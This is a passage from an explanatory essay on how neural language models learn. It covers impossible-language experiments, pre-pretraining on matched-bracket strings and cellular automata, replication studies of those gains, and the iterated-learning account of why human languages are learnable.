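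Other researchers repeated the experiment with languages besides English. *Anything Goes?* (Yang et al., 2025) found that models shared some human preferences, but that real languages as a group were not easier for them than impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that models often learned the impossible version of a language more easily than the real one, and that each language was about as hard to learn as its own altered versions. However, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found a difference between natural and impossible languages.

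Together, these results show that transformers learn some word orders more easily than others, even when the altered text is no less predictable in principle. This counts against the idea that a corpus's information content alone determines what a network learns. But the division between easier and harder orders doesn't match the boundary between possible and impossible human languages, so the experiments give little evidence that networks and people share a bias towards human grammar.

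### Brackets before English

Researchers can also give a network an artificial bias by training it on other data first, a procedure called pre-pretraining. Hu and colleagues used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 30 million tokens of these strings and then on web text. The model needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the loss that a model without pre-pretraining reached after 1.63 billion, or 33 per cent fewer.

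The program that generated the brackets had no access to English, so the brackets contain no information about it. A model can't learn from them that "tea" often follows "a cup of". By the data processing inequality, the benefit has to be computational, so training on brackets must have given the network procedures that make the patterns in English easier to learn. This fits the view that a limited learner has to build structure that its source doesn't supply.

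Two controls support this explanation. Training first on random strings made the later loss worse, so extra training steps alone can't account for the benefit. Strings with the same frequencies of short bracket sequences, but without the matching rule, helped less than strings that followed the rule. Hu and colleagues also removed the half of the attention heads that mattered least for predicting brackets. After training on English, the remaining heads still predicted English better than a random half, so the model had evidently reused them.

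What the network reuses may have little to do with grammar. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. Bracket training lowered the loss on recalling an earlier list of words in all 12 combinations of three smaller model sizes and four text mixtures. On a test of grammar, the gain exceeded ordinary fluctuations in only one combination. Training on cellular automata, whose patterns don't nest like phrases, helped about as much as training on brackets. Training on a task that only required deleting repeated tokens lowered average scores by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful skill is finding a particular earlier position in the text.

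They also report that a 3-billion-parameter model with bracket training averaged 62.3 on ten tests after 63 billion tokens of text, while the same model without it averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. Bracket training therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens, with about 1 per cent more computation.

A month later, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on much of this in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated an experiment from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee and colleagues, 2026), which had reported improvements of up to 8.6 per cent in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Under the original settings, the improvement was 5.4 per cent. Reducing the spread of the random starting embeddings from 1 to 0.02 improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. The size of the starting embeddings had also affected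 whether networks memorised a ring as a map or as a lookup table.

Stern and colleagues then compared methods that used the same total computation. No artificial data produced a lower loss than spending all the computation on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. When they gave the artificial data extra computation, it helped models that saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount a person might learn from. This benefit remained even with well-chosen starting weights, but it was gone by a billion tokens. The models also got worse at predicting the artificial data as soon as training on text began.

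Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting weights, so part of their saving could come from making up for poor ones. But they measured test scores on larger models, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on the loss and used no model above a billion parameters. Repeating the larger experiment with better starting weights would show which difference matters. The firmest result is that when text is limited, a network can gain something useful for English from data that contain no English.

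### When languages adapt to their learners

Experiments that vary the learner and the data separately treat them as independent, but for human language they may not be. Every generation learns its language from the previous one, and whatever children fail to learn disappears. According to the theory of iterated learning, which the linguist Simon Kirby helped develop, this process has made languages learnable.

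In 2008, Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tested this in the laboratory. They made up random words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. A participant learned the words for about half the pictures and then had to name all of them. Those answers became the next participant's training material, and so on for ten generations. When the researchers removed words with more than one meaning from the training material, the languages developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement.

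Such a language is compositional, meaning that the parts of a word determine what it means. Nine parts are enough to name all 27 pictures, so someone who has seen the names of half the pictures can name the rest. Lukas Galke, Yoav Ram and Limor Raviv reported in 2024 that recurrent networks and GPT-3.5 generalised more systematically from artificial languages that were more compositional, as people do.

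A short calculation by Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2007) shows how far this process can go. Suppose that each learner has a bias P(h), the probability it gives to language h before hearing anything. After hearing sentences d, the learner adopts language h′ with probability P(h′ | d), as calculated by Bayes' rule. If the languages of one generation are distributed according to the bias, their sentences have the distribution P(d), and the next generation adopts h′ with probability

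Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′),

where the sum runs over all possible sets of sentences. The bias reproduces itself. As long as learners sometimes misjudge the language they hear, any starting language will eventually give way to this distribution. In the long run, the languages reveal the bias of the learners and nothing about the first speakers.

Real languages also change for other reasons, including contact, migration and the need to say new things. But if the theory is even partly right, it offers another reply to Chomsky. Children may guess the right rule because languages with rules that children don't guess have died out. The theory could also explain why GPT-2 learns English faster than reversed English. English may have adapted to speakers with limited memory who hear words one at a time, and a transformer that predicts one token at a time may find some of the same patterns easy. In that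 case, some of the structure that a model extracts from text came from the biases of earlier human learners.

Hacohen and colleagues found that different networks learn photographs in nearly the same order, even though light and solid objects did not evolve to be easy to learn. Different networks can therefore learn natural data in the same way even if it has not adapted to any learner, so iterated learning is a possible but not a necessary explanation for why language is learnable.
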